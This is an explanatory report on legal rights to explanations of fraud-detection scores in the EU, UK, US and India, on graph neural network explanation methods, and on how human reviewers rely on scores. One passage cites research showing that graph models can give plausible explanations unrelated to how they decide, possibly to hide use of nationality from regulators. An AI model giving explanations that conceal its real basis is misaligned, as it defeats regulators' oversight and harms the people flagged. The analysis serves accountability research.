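In October 2026 an MP asked the department how many claims machine-learning models had referred for investigation, what share it had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. A minister replied that the department doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates for any group (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The minister's statement can be literally true while a model selects people for other checks, since a review tests whether a claim is accurate and the advances model sends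 requests to staff who decide on payment.

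## What the law requires authorities and banks to explain

Agencies often reassure people that a member of staff makes the final decision, but human involvement also reduces what the agency has to explain. In the EU and the UK, the strongest rights to an explanation apply when no person had a real part in the decision. If a caseworker refuses a claim after a flag, the claimant can usually get the reasons for the refusal but may have no right to learn how the system produced the flag.

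### When a score is itself a decision

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules cover simple filters as well as learned models.

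The German company SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said its clients made the decisions. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, held that the score was itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

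The ruling was about credit, but many fraud systems divide the work in the same way. How often an authority acts on its flags is one clue to how strongly it draws on them. Poland's tax administration blocked about one in 440 of the businesses that STIR had flagged in 2025, so a sole trader would struggle to argue that the score decided the matter. Companies can't use the GDPR, which protects only people. An EU office that stopped payments on every match, as the British tax authority did with child benefit, would have a much weaker defence. The rate isn't conclusive, because staff who examine each case properly may still agree with most flags.

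Having staff sign off on an automated decision isn't enough either. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found the company hadn't shown that their role was more than symbolic.

### What an explanation must contain

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the firm told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ordered a proper explanation in October 2019. She was still trying to enforce that order when the EU's highest court ruled on the case more than five years later.

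In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the right to information about the "logic involved" entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles a firm actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because the person couldn't understand it. A model's complexity does not excuse the firm from giving an intelligible explanation. The court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

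Regulators can fine firms that don't properly explain automated decisions. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) discusses a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had rejected credit card applications from people with good credit. The company hadn't properly explained the rejections when the applicants asked.

Neither CJEU ruling concerned a network score, which is harder to explain because it depends on other people. Take the customer in the worked example who sends on 20% of her incoming money within a day and has two contacts, one of them flagged. Her score is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.3. The bank could truthfully tell her either of two things:

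- If neither of your contacts had a flag, you would have scored 0.07.
- If you had sent on less than 8% of your money within a day, we would not have flagged you.

The first explanation is useful, but it reveals that the bank suspects one of two people she knows. The second does not reveal the suspicion about her contact, but it misleads her, so she would probably use her reply to defend her ordinary spending habits when she should be explaining how she knows the contact.

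Under the judgment, when an explanation would include other people's data or trade secrets, the organisation must give the material to the data protection regulator or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a business secret is at stake. CK's case took five years, which is too long for a customer whose wages are in a blocked account.

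### The ruling against SyRI

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, but a Dutch court found a fraud detection system unlawful without deciding whether it made any. The system, SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), let Dutch authorities combine records on matters such as tax, benefits, housing and debts. A risk model then flagged people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud, and officials decided whether to investigate. There is no public evidence that SyRI scored people by their neighbours in a graph.

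On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to process data, but they objected that nobody outside the government could check how it processed the data. The state had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators because it said people could then adjust their behaviour. The court therefore couldn't verify the state's claim that the model was fairly simple.

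The judges found other safeguards lacking too. The authorities didn't have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a risk report about them, and no independent body had to review a project before it began. The authorities had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, and without access to the model, the court couldn't rule out that it linked poverty or a migration background to fraud.

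The court did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22, although it thought that a report significantly affected a person's private life. The ruling is therefore useful against systems in which a human makes the final decision. Its value as a precedent is limited because it comes from a first-instance court and concerns one Dutch law. The government remained free to pass a better law, and the ruling gave nobody a right to an explanation of their own score.

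### What the AI Act covers

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* fills part of this gap. An organisation that bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the affected person, even if a human made the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

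A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a fixed list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the list with examples, some of them about fraud.

| Purpose of the system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Flagging benefit applications for a caseworker to check for fraud | Yes |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
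| Detecting forged documents in loan applications | No |
| Monitoring bank customers for money laundering | No, unless the system also helps assess credit |
| Non-punitive compliance checks by a tax office | No |
| Profiling people for the police to detect crimes | Yes |
| Assessing companies only | No |

The benefit example matters because many agencies describe their models as only aids for staff. The European Commission reasons that a flag determines who faces extra scrutiny, delay or suspension, so it affects access to the benefit no matter who makes the final decision. An office also can't avoid the rules by splitting its software into a record-linking tool and a scoring tool if the two together influence the decision.

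The Act requires less explanation from banks. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud from its entry on credit scoring. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the exemption is narrow and doesn't cover anti-money-laundering checks, but these usually fall outside the entry because they don't assess credit. The bank that flags Cleo for receiving Ben's money therefore doesn't owe her an explanation under Article 86. The stakes make this hard to justify, since the draft guidelines count a bank account among the essential private services. The Act treats a system that helps a bank refuse a small loan as high-risk, but not necessarily one that helps it close an account.

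The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a travel-record match with a fixed limit on time abroad, like the one used on British child benefit claimants.

### When the AI Act's rights begin

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems on this list. It did not amend Article 86, and *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that provisions the Omnibus doesn't address keep their dates. The right to an explanation has therefore formally existed since August 2026. But it depends on a high-risk classification that doesn't apply until December 2027, so an agency could reply that it has no high-risk system yet, and whether that reply would succeed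 is unsettled.

A system already in use in December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefit office that has run the same model since 2025 may therefore not have to give its first Article 86 explanation until six years after the Act entered into force, and a bank that never redesigns its old credit-scoring system might never have to give one. Critics warn in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the delay weakens the law.

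The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2027 as the deadline for the final guidelines, so the classifications in the table could still change.

### The rule for money-laundering checks

The European Union's (2024) anti-money-laundering regulation starts to apply on 10 July 2027. Article 76 lets banks use automated processes and AI, but requires meaningful human intervention in decisions such as whether to accept a customer or how closely to check one. The customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion to the authorities.

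How much customers are told depends on how widely banks interpret this exception. Suppose a bank reports Cleo and closes her account over the same payment from Ben. On a narrow reading, the bank must keep the report secret but can cite the payment as the reason for the closure. On a broad reading, the closure itself is related to the report, so the customers who most need an explanation get none. The narrow reading fits the text better, because a right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the decision was about.

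### Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 from February 2026. Organisations may now let a computer make significant decisions on almost any lawful ground, where they previously needed a contract, a law or consent. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must give people information about any significant automated decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide a human reviewer.

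These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions don't know which requests for an advance its model has flagged, so a refusal is hard to describe as automated. Not knowing this protects well against rubber-stamping, but it also means that a claimant has no right under these rules to an explanation of the flag. The two CJEU judgments don't bind British courts, but the courts may take them into account.

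The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, and its best-known duty to explain comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that turns down a credit application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. It doesn't have to explain how each reason affected the result. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that acts against somebody because of a consumer report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report, so that they can get a copy and dispute mistakes. This can help a customer whom a bank rejects over a record of past account misuse, but usually not if the bank relied on a score it calculated from its own data.

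US federal law instead requires banks to keep suspicious activity reports (SARs) secret. A bank may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a report, or disclose information that would reveal that the report exists. Ordinary payment records don't become secret just because a SAR mentions them, so a bank can still ask Cleo why Ben sent her €2,000.

### The case for secrecy

EU law has a similar tipping-off ban, which covers both the report and any money-laundering analysis the bank is carrying out or may carry out. The ban exists because, if a bank told Dan it had reported him, he could empty the account before investigators acted and warn whoever recruited him.

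The ban also encourages banks to say little to customers they haven't reported. Suppose a bank closes 100 accounts after reporting 40 of the customers. If it explains only the other 60 closures, the 40 can guess that they were reported. The safest course is to send all 100 the same uninformative letter. The bank could instead ask all 100 about the payments that worried it, which would also hide whom it had reported. This would alert some real mules that the bank had noticed something, but banks already take that risk. TSB, for example, asked Mr O to explain the activity on his account after it had received fraud reports.

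Silence also affects many innocent people. In the earlier calculation, which assumed one mule per 1,000 accounts, 85% of flags were wrong. The share should be lower among customers whom a bank reports, because analysts will already have cleared some of those wrongly flagged.

The other argument for secrecy is that criminals will game a system they understand. Under the formula from the worked examples, a mule who forwards all his money within a day and has one flagged contact out of four scores 0.50. If he knew the formula and the threshold of 0.3, he could easily lower his score by making small purchases from 23 new shops. His flagged contact would then be one of 27, and his score would fall just below 0.30. Publishing weights and thresholds could therefore seriously weaken detection.

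But the gaming argument applies only to facts that a person can change, so it covers less than authorities tend to claim. Nobody can game a model by changing their age, so secrecy about whether a model uses age mainly protects the agency from criticism. Telling Cleo that her flag arose from a payment by Ben also reveals much less than publishing the formula. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* that people can't challenge errors in a decision if they don't know why it went against them.

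Under EU law, secrecy is an exception that must be justified. Article 23 of the GDPR lets a country restrict people's rights in order to fight crime or collect tax, but only through necessary and proportionate legislation that sets out safeguards. The legislation should also provide for people to be told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. Police work comes under a separate directive, which lets a data protection authority check the records on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see them.

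Such confidential checks work well for some mistakes. A regulator can find out whether a model uses nationality or whether a bank applied its own threshold, but it can't know that Cleo sold Ben a scooter. If only the customer has the evidence that would clear her, somebody has to tell her enough for her to realise that it matters.

### Three people

Suppose a benefit office in the EU refuses Eva's claim because it has merged her record with that of another person with the same name. Her most useful right is to get a copy of her data, which she can do whether or not a computer made the decision. If the office believes the other person's income is hers, the copy should include that income, and she will probably spot the mistake quickly. She can then demand a correction, in addition to any appeal against the refusal. If the match practically decided the case, she can also ask for the logic behind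 it and, once the high-risk rules apply to the office's system, for an explanation under Article 86.

A British claimant could also request a copy. In the United States, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 generally requires agencies that match computer records for federal benefits to verify the result independently before they cut or refuse a payment. They must also notify the person and usually allow 30 days for a reply. Such a rule would have helped British families whose child benefit stopped because of faulty travel records.

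Cleo, whose bank has closed her account, can request her data too, but the bank may withhold anything that would reveal a suspicion report. If software closed the account on its own, the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the logic. If an analyst made the decision, she has to wait until July 2027 for a right to an explanation under the anti-money-laundering regulation, and even then the bank may invoke the exception for suspicion reports. Britain has separate rules on how much notice and what reasons she gets. In the United States, closing a current account doesn't trigger the credit notice, because the account isn't credit.

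Finn, the landlord with twenty tenants, has the weakest rights during a tax audit. Choosing him for an audit may not count as a decision with significant effects, and the AI Act's list leaves out tax checks that aren't punitive. If the tax office used a system to find suspects for a criminal case, the list's law enforcement entries could apply. British organisations can withhold data when disclosing it would be likely to prejudice the collection of tax. US law lets the tax authority keep its standards for selecting returns secret if it determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

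Finn can see what the auditor asks about, and he should be able to answer most of it with his leases. But he can't tell from his own file whether the system picks landlords from his part of town, or people with foreign surnames, more often than others. People outside the tax office could know this only if it published audit rates by group.

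## What explanations and human reviewers catch

A right to an explanation helps Cleo only if the explanation correctly describes what the model did and the analyst reading it can tell a good reason from a bad one. Researchers have often tested the software that produces explanations, but less often the people who use it.

### How GNNExplainer finds the links behind a score

In *GNNExplainer* (2019), Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues described a widely used method for finding the few links that matter most to a graph neural network's score. It takes a trained model and one of its predictions, Y, and looks for a small part of the graph, G, and a few columns of data, X, that maximise

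H(Y) − H(Y | G, X)

where H measures uncertainty. The first term is fixed because the model is already trained, so the method looks for the small subgraph on which the model is most certain of its prediction.

It can't try every subgraph, because a customer with only 30 links has more than a billion of them. Instead it works in steps:

1. Give every link a weight between 0 and 1. Together these weights form the edge mask. Each column of data gets a similar weight.
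2. Run the model with the weighted links and columns.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce −ln(probability of the original prediction), plus a penalty for keeping many links. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. Delete the links with low weights. The remaining links and columns are the explanation.

Suppose the bank's graph contains payments but not shared addresses. Cleo's two neighbours are then Ben, who has a flag, and Finn, who doesn't. Her own feature is 0.2, so she scores 0.35 under the formula from the worked examples, above the threshold of 0.3.

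| Links kept | Flagged share of neighbours | Cleo's score | −ln(score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/2 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Only Ben's payment to Cleo | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Only Cleo's rent to Finn | 0 | 0.07 | 2.67 |

If both links start with a weight of 0.5, the score is the original 0.35. Changing the weight of Ben's link to 0.9 and Finn's to 0.1 raises the weighted flagged share to 0.9 and the score to 0.73. The weights keep moving this way until only Ben's payment is left, and the analyst gets a single line, "Ben → Cleo, €2,000".

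This explanation is correct, because Cleo would have scored 0.07 without Ben's payment. But the method left out her regular rent because it lowered the score, and an analyst would want to know about ordinary payments like that. When a model averages neighbours, a method that searches for links supporting a flag tends to leave out the links that count against it.

A reviewer also can't use the explanation to tell Cleo from Dan. Dan's only neighbour is Ben, so his explanation is "Ben → Dan, €1,000". Both explanations correctly show which link raised the score, but only one of the two people is a mule. Whether the link is evidence of fraud depends on why Ben sent the money, which the graph doesn't record.

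### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity measures whether an explanation matches the model. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives two versions. The first is the drop in the score after removing the highlighted links, which should be large. For Cleo it is 0.35 − 0.07 = 0.28. The second is the drop after keeping only the highlighted links, which should be small. For Cleo it is 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45, so the score more than doubles. The explanation looks excellent by both measures, but it makes the case against her look much stronger than her actual score does.

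Removing links can distort fidelity scores because it creates graphs unlike those the model learned from. For this reason, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses fidelity to compare methods, not to measure whether an explanation makes sense.

Stability has two meanings. In the survey, an explanation is stable if slight changes to the graph barely affect it. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, instead ask whether a method gives the same explanation when run twice on the same customer and model. Some methods don't, because they start from random weights or use random samples.

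Nerini and colleagues, some of whom work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, compared eight methods on about two million explanations. To measure fidelity, they removed links in the order of importance each method assigned and checked how often the prediction weakened faster than when they removed links in random order. Random guessing would score roughly 0.5. The table shows results for four of the methods on node classification tasks.

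| Method | Fidelity, links | Fidelity, columns of data | Stability, links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

GNNExplainer was good at picking out columns but barely better than chance at ranking links, which are the reason for using a graph. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input by how sharply the score changes with it, did much better and took about a hundredth of a second. GraphMask's result below 0.5 doesn't prove that it is worse than guessing, because ties counted as failures. None of the datasets was about fraud, and Nerini and colleagues advise measuring fidelity again before live use, on at least 200 cases from an organisation's own data.

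Earlier tests had favoured GNNExplainer. Ying and colleagues hid patterns in artificial graphs, such as 80 five-node "houses", trained a model to recognise each node's place in the pattern, and checked whether the explanations contained the pattern's links. GNNExplainer was 17% more accurate than the alternatives on average. But Ying and colleagues made each explanation the same size as the right answer, which nobody knows for a bank customer. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) also used planted patterns, and found that GNNExplainer recovered part of the pattern while a simple gradient method missed it entirely.

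The results conflict mainly because some tests measure whether an explanation finds the pattern that defines the correct label, while others measure whether it finds what the model used. If the planted pattern is a house, a model may have learned to recognise houses by some other clue, and an explanation that points to the house would then be wrong about the model. An analyst needs to know both, since a model can reach a correct flag for a bad reason.

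Some graph neural networks are designed to select a subgraph as the explanation while making a prediction. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that these networks can predict perfectly and still give explanations unrelated to how they decide, and that most fidelity measures can miss this. It can happen by accident, but someone could also do it deliberately to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. For example, a benefit office could show a regulator a plausible set of links while its model relied on nationality.

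When a bank retrains its model, the explanations of the model's scores may change too. Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, compared four kinds of model on 590,540 card payments. Explanations of the tree-based XGBoost had the highest fidelity on fraud cases, while those of a model that reads payments in sequence were the most consistent after retraining. A bank may therefore have to choose between fidelity and consistency. The graph model did no better than an identical network without links, so explaining its scores by their links would have been of little use.

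### Explaining a laundering scheme

Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, tested explanations on IBM's simulated payments, where the simulator records which payments belong to the same laundering scheme. They took 35 laundering payments, five from each of seven patterns, and checked whether GNNExplainer highlighted the rest of the scheme. They scored each explanation by its overlap with the scheme, which is the number of payments in both divided by the number in either.

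| Laundering pattern | Overlap, GNNExplainer | Overlap, attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random chain of payments | 48% | 39% |
| Many accounts pay one | 35% | 12% |
| Money splits, then reunites | 20% | 1% |
| Cycle | 18% | 2% |
| One account pays many | 17% | 5% |
| Money reunites, then splits | 8% | 13% |
| Several layers of accounts | 4% | 2% |
| Average | 21% | 11% |

Averaged over the seven patterns, only about 31% of the payments GNNExplainer highlighted belonged to the scheme, though this was far better than the 1% for links chosen at random. GNNExplainer also did about twice as well as the attention weights, the model's own record of which neighbours counted most. Some of the other highlighted payments may have influenced the model, but an analyst who treated every highlighted payment as part of the scheme would mostly be looking at people outside it.

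The layered schemes did worst partly because the model uses data from at most three steps away, which covered less than a quarter of each scheme. An explanation cannot include links that the model never used.

All 35 payments were laundering, so the test doesn't show what an explanation looks like when the flag is wrong, which is what a reviewer needs to recognise. GNNExplainer will find the links that best support a flag whether or not the flag is correct.

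### From numbers to written reasons

Some banks now turn such explanations into prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. Its first stage is a tree-based model, not a graph neural network, but 47 of the 280 columns it uses for each customer describe the customer's connections, such as the number of connected customers whom the bank has reported. The second stage uses SHAP, which divides a prediction into the contributions of the individual columns. A language model then receives the ten largest contributions and writes the analyst a short list of reasons for suspicion.

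Analysts confirmed 89% of this system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules, while alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. Rejected alerts therefore fell from about 82 a month to about 33. This is a large improvement, but the analysts saw the score and the written reasons when they decided, so the 89% could include innocent customers whom they confirmed because the reasons were convincing.

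Evaluators also scored texts that three language models wrote about 20 alerts, with 5 as the top score. For factual accuracy, the model that the bank chose scored 4.20 and the others 3.65 and 2.55. The most common errors were exaggerating contributions, occasionally by a factor of ten, and misreading the ratio between money coming in and money going out. The bank's researchers warn of "plausible-sounding" statements that subtly misrepresent the evidence. As in the laundering study, all the alerts were confirmed cases, so the evaluation doesn't show how the models write about innocent customers.

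An explanation can also be accurate and still give a weak reason. One of the published examples lists a recent rise in activity, five open accounts, a newly opened account and an "entity" that has been around for over 32 years. The language model wrote that this "could indicate an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". The 32 years is probably the customer's age, which had the largest influence on the detection model overall, but it could be the time they had been with the bank. Neither is suspicious. The analyst confirmed the customer as a mule, but the same explanation would fit somebody who had just bought a flat and opened a savings account.

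A small change in wording could make Cleo's case sound worse. The accurate statement "one of her two contacts has a flag" could become "half of the customer's counterparties are linked to suspected fraud". The second version is also true, but it suggests a pattern of behaviour, and it leaves out the scooter because the model never had that information.

*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) proposes a safeguard for suspicious activity reports drafted by a language model. Every statement about a payment or counterparty would have to correspond to a SHAP contribution above a set size. This would stop the language model from inventing reasons and let an auditor trace each statement to a number. A statement about Cleo's link to Ben would still pass, because that link contributes more to her score than anything else.

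### Experiments with fraud analysts

Analysts at OCBC reported that the written reasons made alerts easier to assess. Two earlier experiments suggest caution about such reports. In both, three professional fraud analysts reviewed purchases from a large online retailer that were hard for its model to classify. The model was a collection of decision trees and didn't use a graph. The explanations listed the six columns that had contributed most to the score.

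In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave the analysts 200 purchases with only the purchase data, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 for each of three explanation methods. They selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, which means guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The analysts' accuracy fell from 62% with the data alone to 51% with the score. With explanations it was between 57% and 60%, but the gain over the score alone could have been due to chance.

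Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022). They kept the real share of fraud, 15%, used 500 purchases for each condition, and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also added two placebo explanations of the score, one using randomly chosen columns and the other using irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

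| What the analysts had | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Innocent purchases rejected, 2022 | Fraud caught, 2022 | Seconds per purchase, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 62% | 77% | 19% | 49% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 12% | 49% | 51 |
| Data, score and a real explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 8–12% | 38–41% | 58–67 |
| Data, score and random columns | – | 83% | 10% | 39% | 56 |
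| Data, score and irrelevant columns | – | 81% | 10% | 30% | 62 |

In the second experiment, the score helped. Analysts worked faster and rejected fewer innocent purchases, without catching less fraud. Real explanations slowed them down and brought no significant improvement in their decisions or in the revenue that the retailer lost through mistakes. The placebos did about as well. (Approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate.)

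The explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decision in 12% of cases with the data alone, 24% with the score, and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. Praise from analysts is therefore weak evidence that an explanation helps them. This applies to written reasons too, and OCBC's researchers didn't compare theirs with a placebo or with the score alone.

The score also made analysts less likely to ask for help. They passed 5.9% of purchases to a senior colleague when they had only the data, and 2.2% when they also had the score. That colleague would often do more research or contact the customer, so a score can remove an innocent customer's chance to explain. The two experiments can't show how other reviewers would behave, because they used only three analysts, who went through the stages in the same order. Reviewers might also take more care when blocking somebody's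 wages than when rejecting a purchase, because the consequences are more serious.

### Following the score

People who rely too much on a system may follow its wrong advice or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Several studies outside fraud detection suggest that human review doesn't reliably prevent either error.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without a risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the difference in how they treated racial groups. Deference can also fade, as it did among judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions when they received a risk tool, then gradually returned to their old habits.

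The most worrying result for flagged people is Sele and Chugunova's finding, summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), that human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was among the least accurate. In a study of child-welfare hotlines, by contrast, staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. One plausible reason is that they could compare the score with what the caller had told them. An analyst who has only Cleo's payments and a score based on them has no separate information to check the score against.

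Reviewers may also trust a system because of what they think it is. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines how human review could fail with Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers. Caseworkers may not expect errors because they believe the tool simply applies the law, but it can still have faults, such as a badly maintained database. The paper doesn't measure how often caseworkers accept a mistake.

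A better model can make the remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied face recognition, where a false positive is a match between two different people. Even untrained reviewers caught some of these errors. When the researchers made the software stricter, it produced fewer false matches, but reviewers caught a smaller share of them, presumably because the remaining pairs looked more alike.

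The same could happen with fraud flags. Suppose a bank wrongly flags 100 customers a month and its reviewers clear 80 of them, leaving 20 under suspicion. The bank then raises its threshold and wrongly flags only 40, but these 40 closely resemble money mules, and reviewers clear just 15. That leaves 25 innocent customers under suspicion, five more than before, even though the model wrongly flags fewer people.

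### Testing the reviewers

The face recognition study recommends evaluating the software and its reviewers as a team. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) makes a similar case for fraud detection in US federal agencies. Ugale argues that examiners under pressure predictably rely too much on risk scores and favour familiar fraud patterns, and that pilots and audits should test how people use a tool as well as its accuracy.

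One such audit would mix files of known innocent customers into the reviewers' queue and count how many they clear. Without that count, it is hard to interpret the share of alerts that reviewers reject, which was 11% at OCBC. Assuming analysts confirmed all the real mules, 11% of the alerts were wrong if they recognised every innocent customer, and 22% were wrong if they recognised only half. In the second case, half of the wrongly flagged customers now have a record as a mule, and that record becomes a label for the next version of the model.

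Software can also decide which cases need a human reviewer. Shahbazi and colleagues used conformal prediction, which sets cut-offs from past cases so that the correct label is included a chosen share of the time. A payment that could be either laundering or normal goes to an analyst, and one with a single possible label counts as a confident decision. At the 90% setting, their best model gave 14.6% of the 1.24 million test payments, about 180,000, the single label "illicit". Only 2,094 payments in the whole test were laundering, so roughly 99 in 100 of these "confident" labels were wrong. The method is designed to include the right label for most laundering payments and most normal ones, but when laundering is this rare, it can do that and still be wrong about most of the payments it labels illicit. An analyst should review those payments too.

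Requiring reviewers to make their own decision before they see the system's advice may help more. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that this makes people rely less on the advice. The blind checks on British benefit advances are a strict version of this rule. The same summary reports that explanations can make people rely more on a system, but reduce excessive reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A reviewer can easily check "Ben paid Cleo €2,000 on this date", but not a list of SHAP values.

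### What a reviewer needs to overturn a flag

To clear Cleo, the analyst needs four things that a score and a list of contributions don't provide.

| Needed | In Cleo's case | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The link | One payment of €2,000 from Ben | Shows that "half of her counterparties" means one person |
| Its source | The bank's payment records, and Ada's report about Ben | Separates a victim's report from a guess or another score |
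| Its date | Hours after the fraud, and before Ada reported it | Shows that Cleo couldn't have known about the report |
| An innocent alternative | The sale of a scooter, with the advertisement and messages | Explains the payment |

The reviewer needs to know the source of both the link and the neighbour's flag. If the bank connected two people because their records looked similar, the reviewer should first check that the link is real. If Ben's flag came from the same model, it adds little to the case against Cleo, because two scores can support each other without any outside evidence. Ada's report is much stronger evidence, but it concerns only Ben.

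Dates matter because investigators often know more than the customer did at the time. A payment from Ben a week after the bank had warned Cleo about him would look different from one before the warning. Dates can also expose mistakes in the data, such as a shared address that Cleo left before Ben moved in.

An innocent explanation has to be specific enough to check. "She may have sold something" fits nearly every payment, including Dan's. An advertisement from before the payment, messages about the price and a buyer who collected the scooter would be hard to invent afterwards. Asking why a stranger sent the money clears Cleo, but it strengthens the case against Dan if he can't explain the €1,000 he received.

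The bank can usually find the first three items in its own systems if the software keeps the source and date of every link. Only Cleo has the fourth, so the reviewer needs time to wait for her answer and the authority to act on it. At OCBC, three analysts shared about 300 alerts a month, or roughly five each per working day, which leaves time for a phone call. The analysts in the retailer's experiments spent about a minute on each purchase.

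## How a frozen or closed account is challenged

Cleo's scooter advertisement can clear her only if someone is required to read it. Whether anyone reads it depends on the country, who blocked the account, and how long she can manage without the money. India's public record is especially full because a national system there automatically follows stolen money from account to account, and the High Courts have ruled on many of the resulting freezes.

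### How one complaint reaches a stranger's account

A victim of payment fraud in India can report it to a national cybercrime portal. The report goes to the Citizen Financial Cyber Fraud Reporting and Management System (CFCFRMS), which connects police forces with banks and payment companies. In *Problem With CFCFRMS*, the Indian advocate Vikram Singh Kushwaha (2026) explains that each complaint starts an automated search that moves from account to account and marks as much of the disputed money as it can trace back to the fraud.

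The platform traces payments. As far as the public record shows, it does this by rule and doesn't score anyone with a learned model, so its mistakes are evidence about tracing, not graph neural networks. MuleHunter.AI, which banks use to look for money mules among their own customers, is a separate tool.

The search counts distance in layers. If Ada had reported her loss in India, Ben would be in layer 1, Cleo and Dan in layer 2, and Finn in layer 3, because Cleo paid him rent. The search would not reach Eva, because no money flowed from the others to her. The graph neural network in the worked example did raise her score, though, because it passed data in both directions.

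Kushwaha describes an architecture firm in Kochi whose bank put a hold on more than ₹1.35 million (₹100 is roughly one euro) without notice. The bank said only that police in Mumbai had ordered the hold after a complaint from a man in Gujarat, and declined to share the order. The police didn't answer calls or emails. It eventually turned out that the system had marked two transactions, in layers 9 and 10. One was an advance from a genuine client and the other a transfer from the firm's own account.

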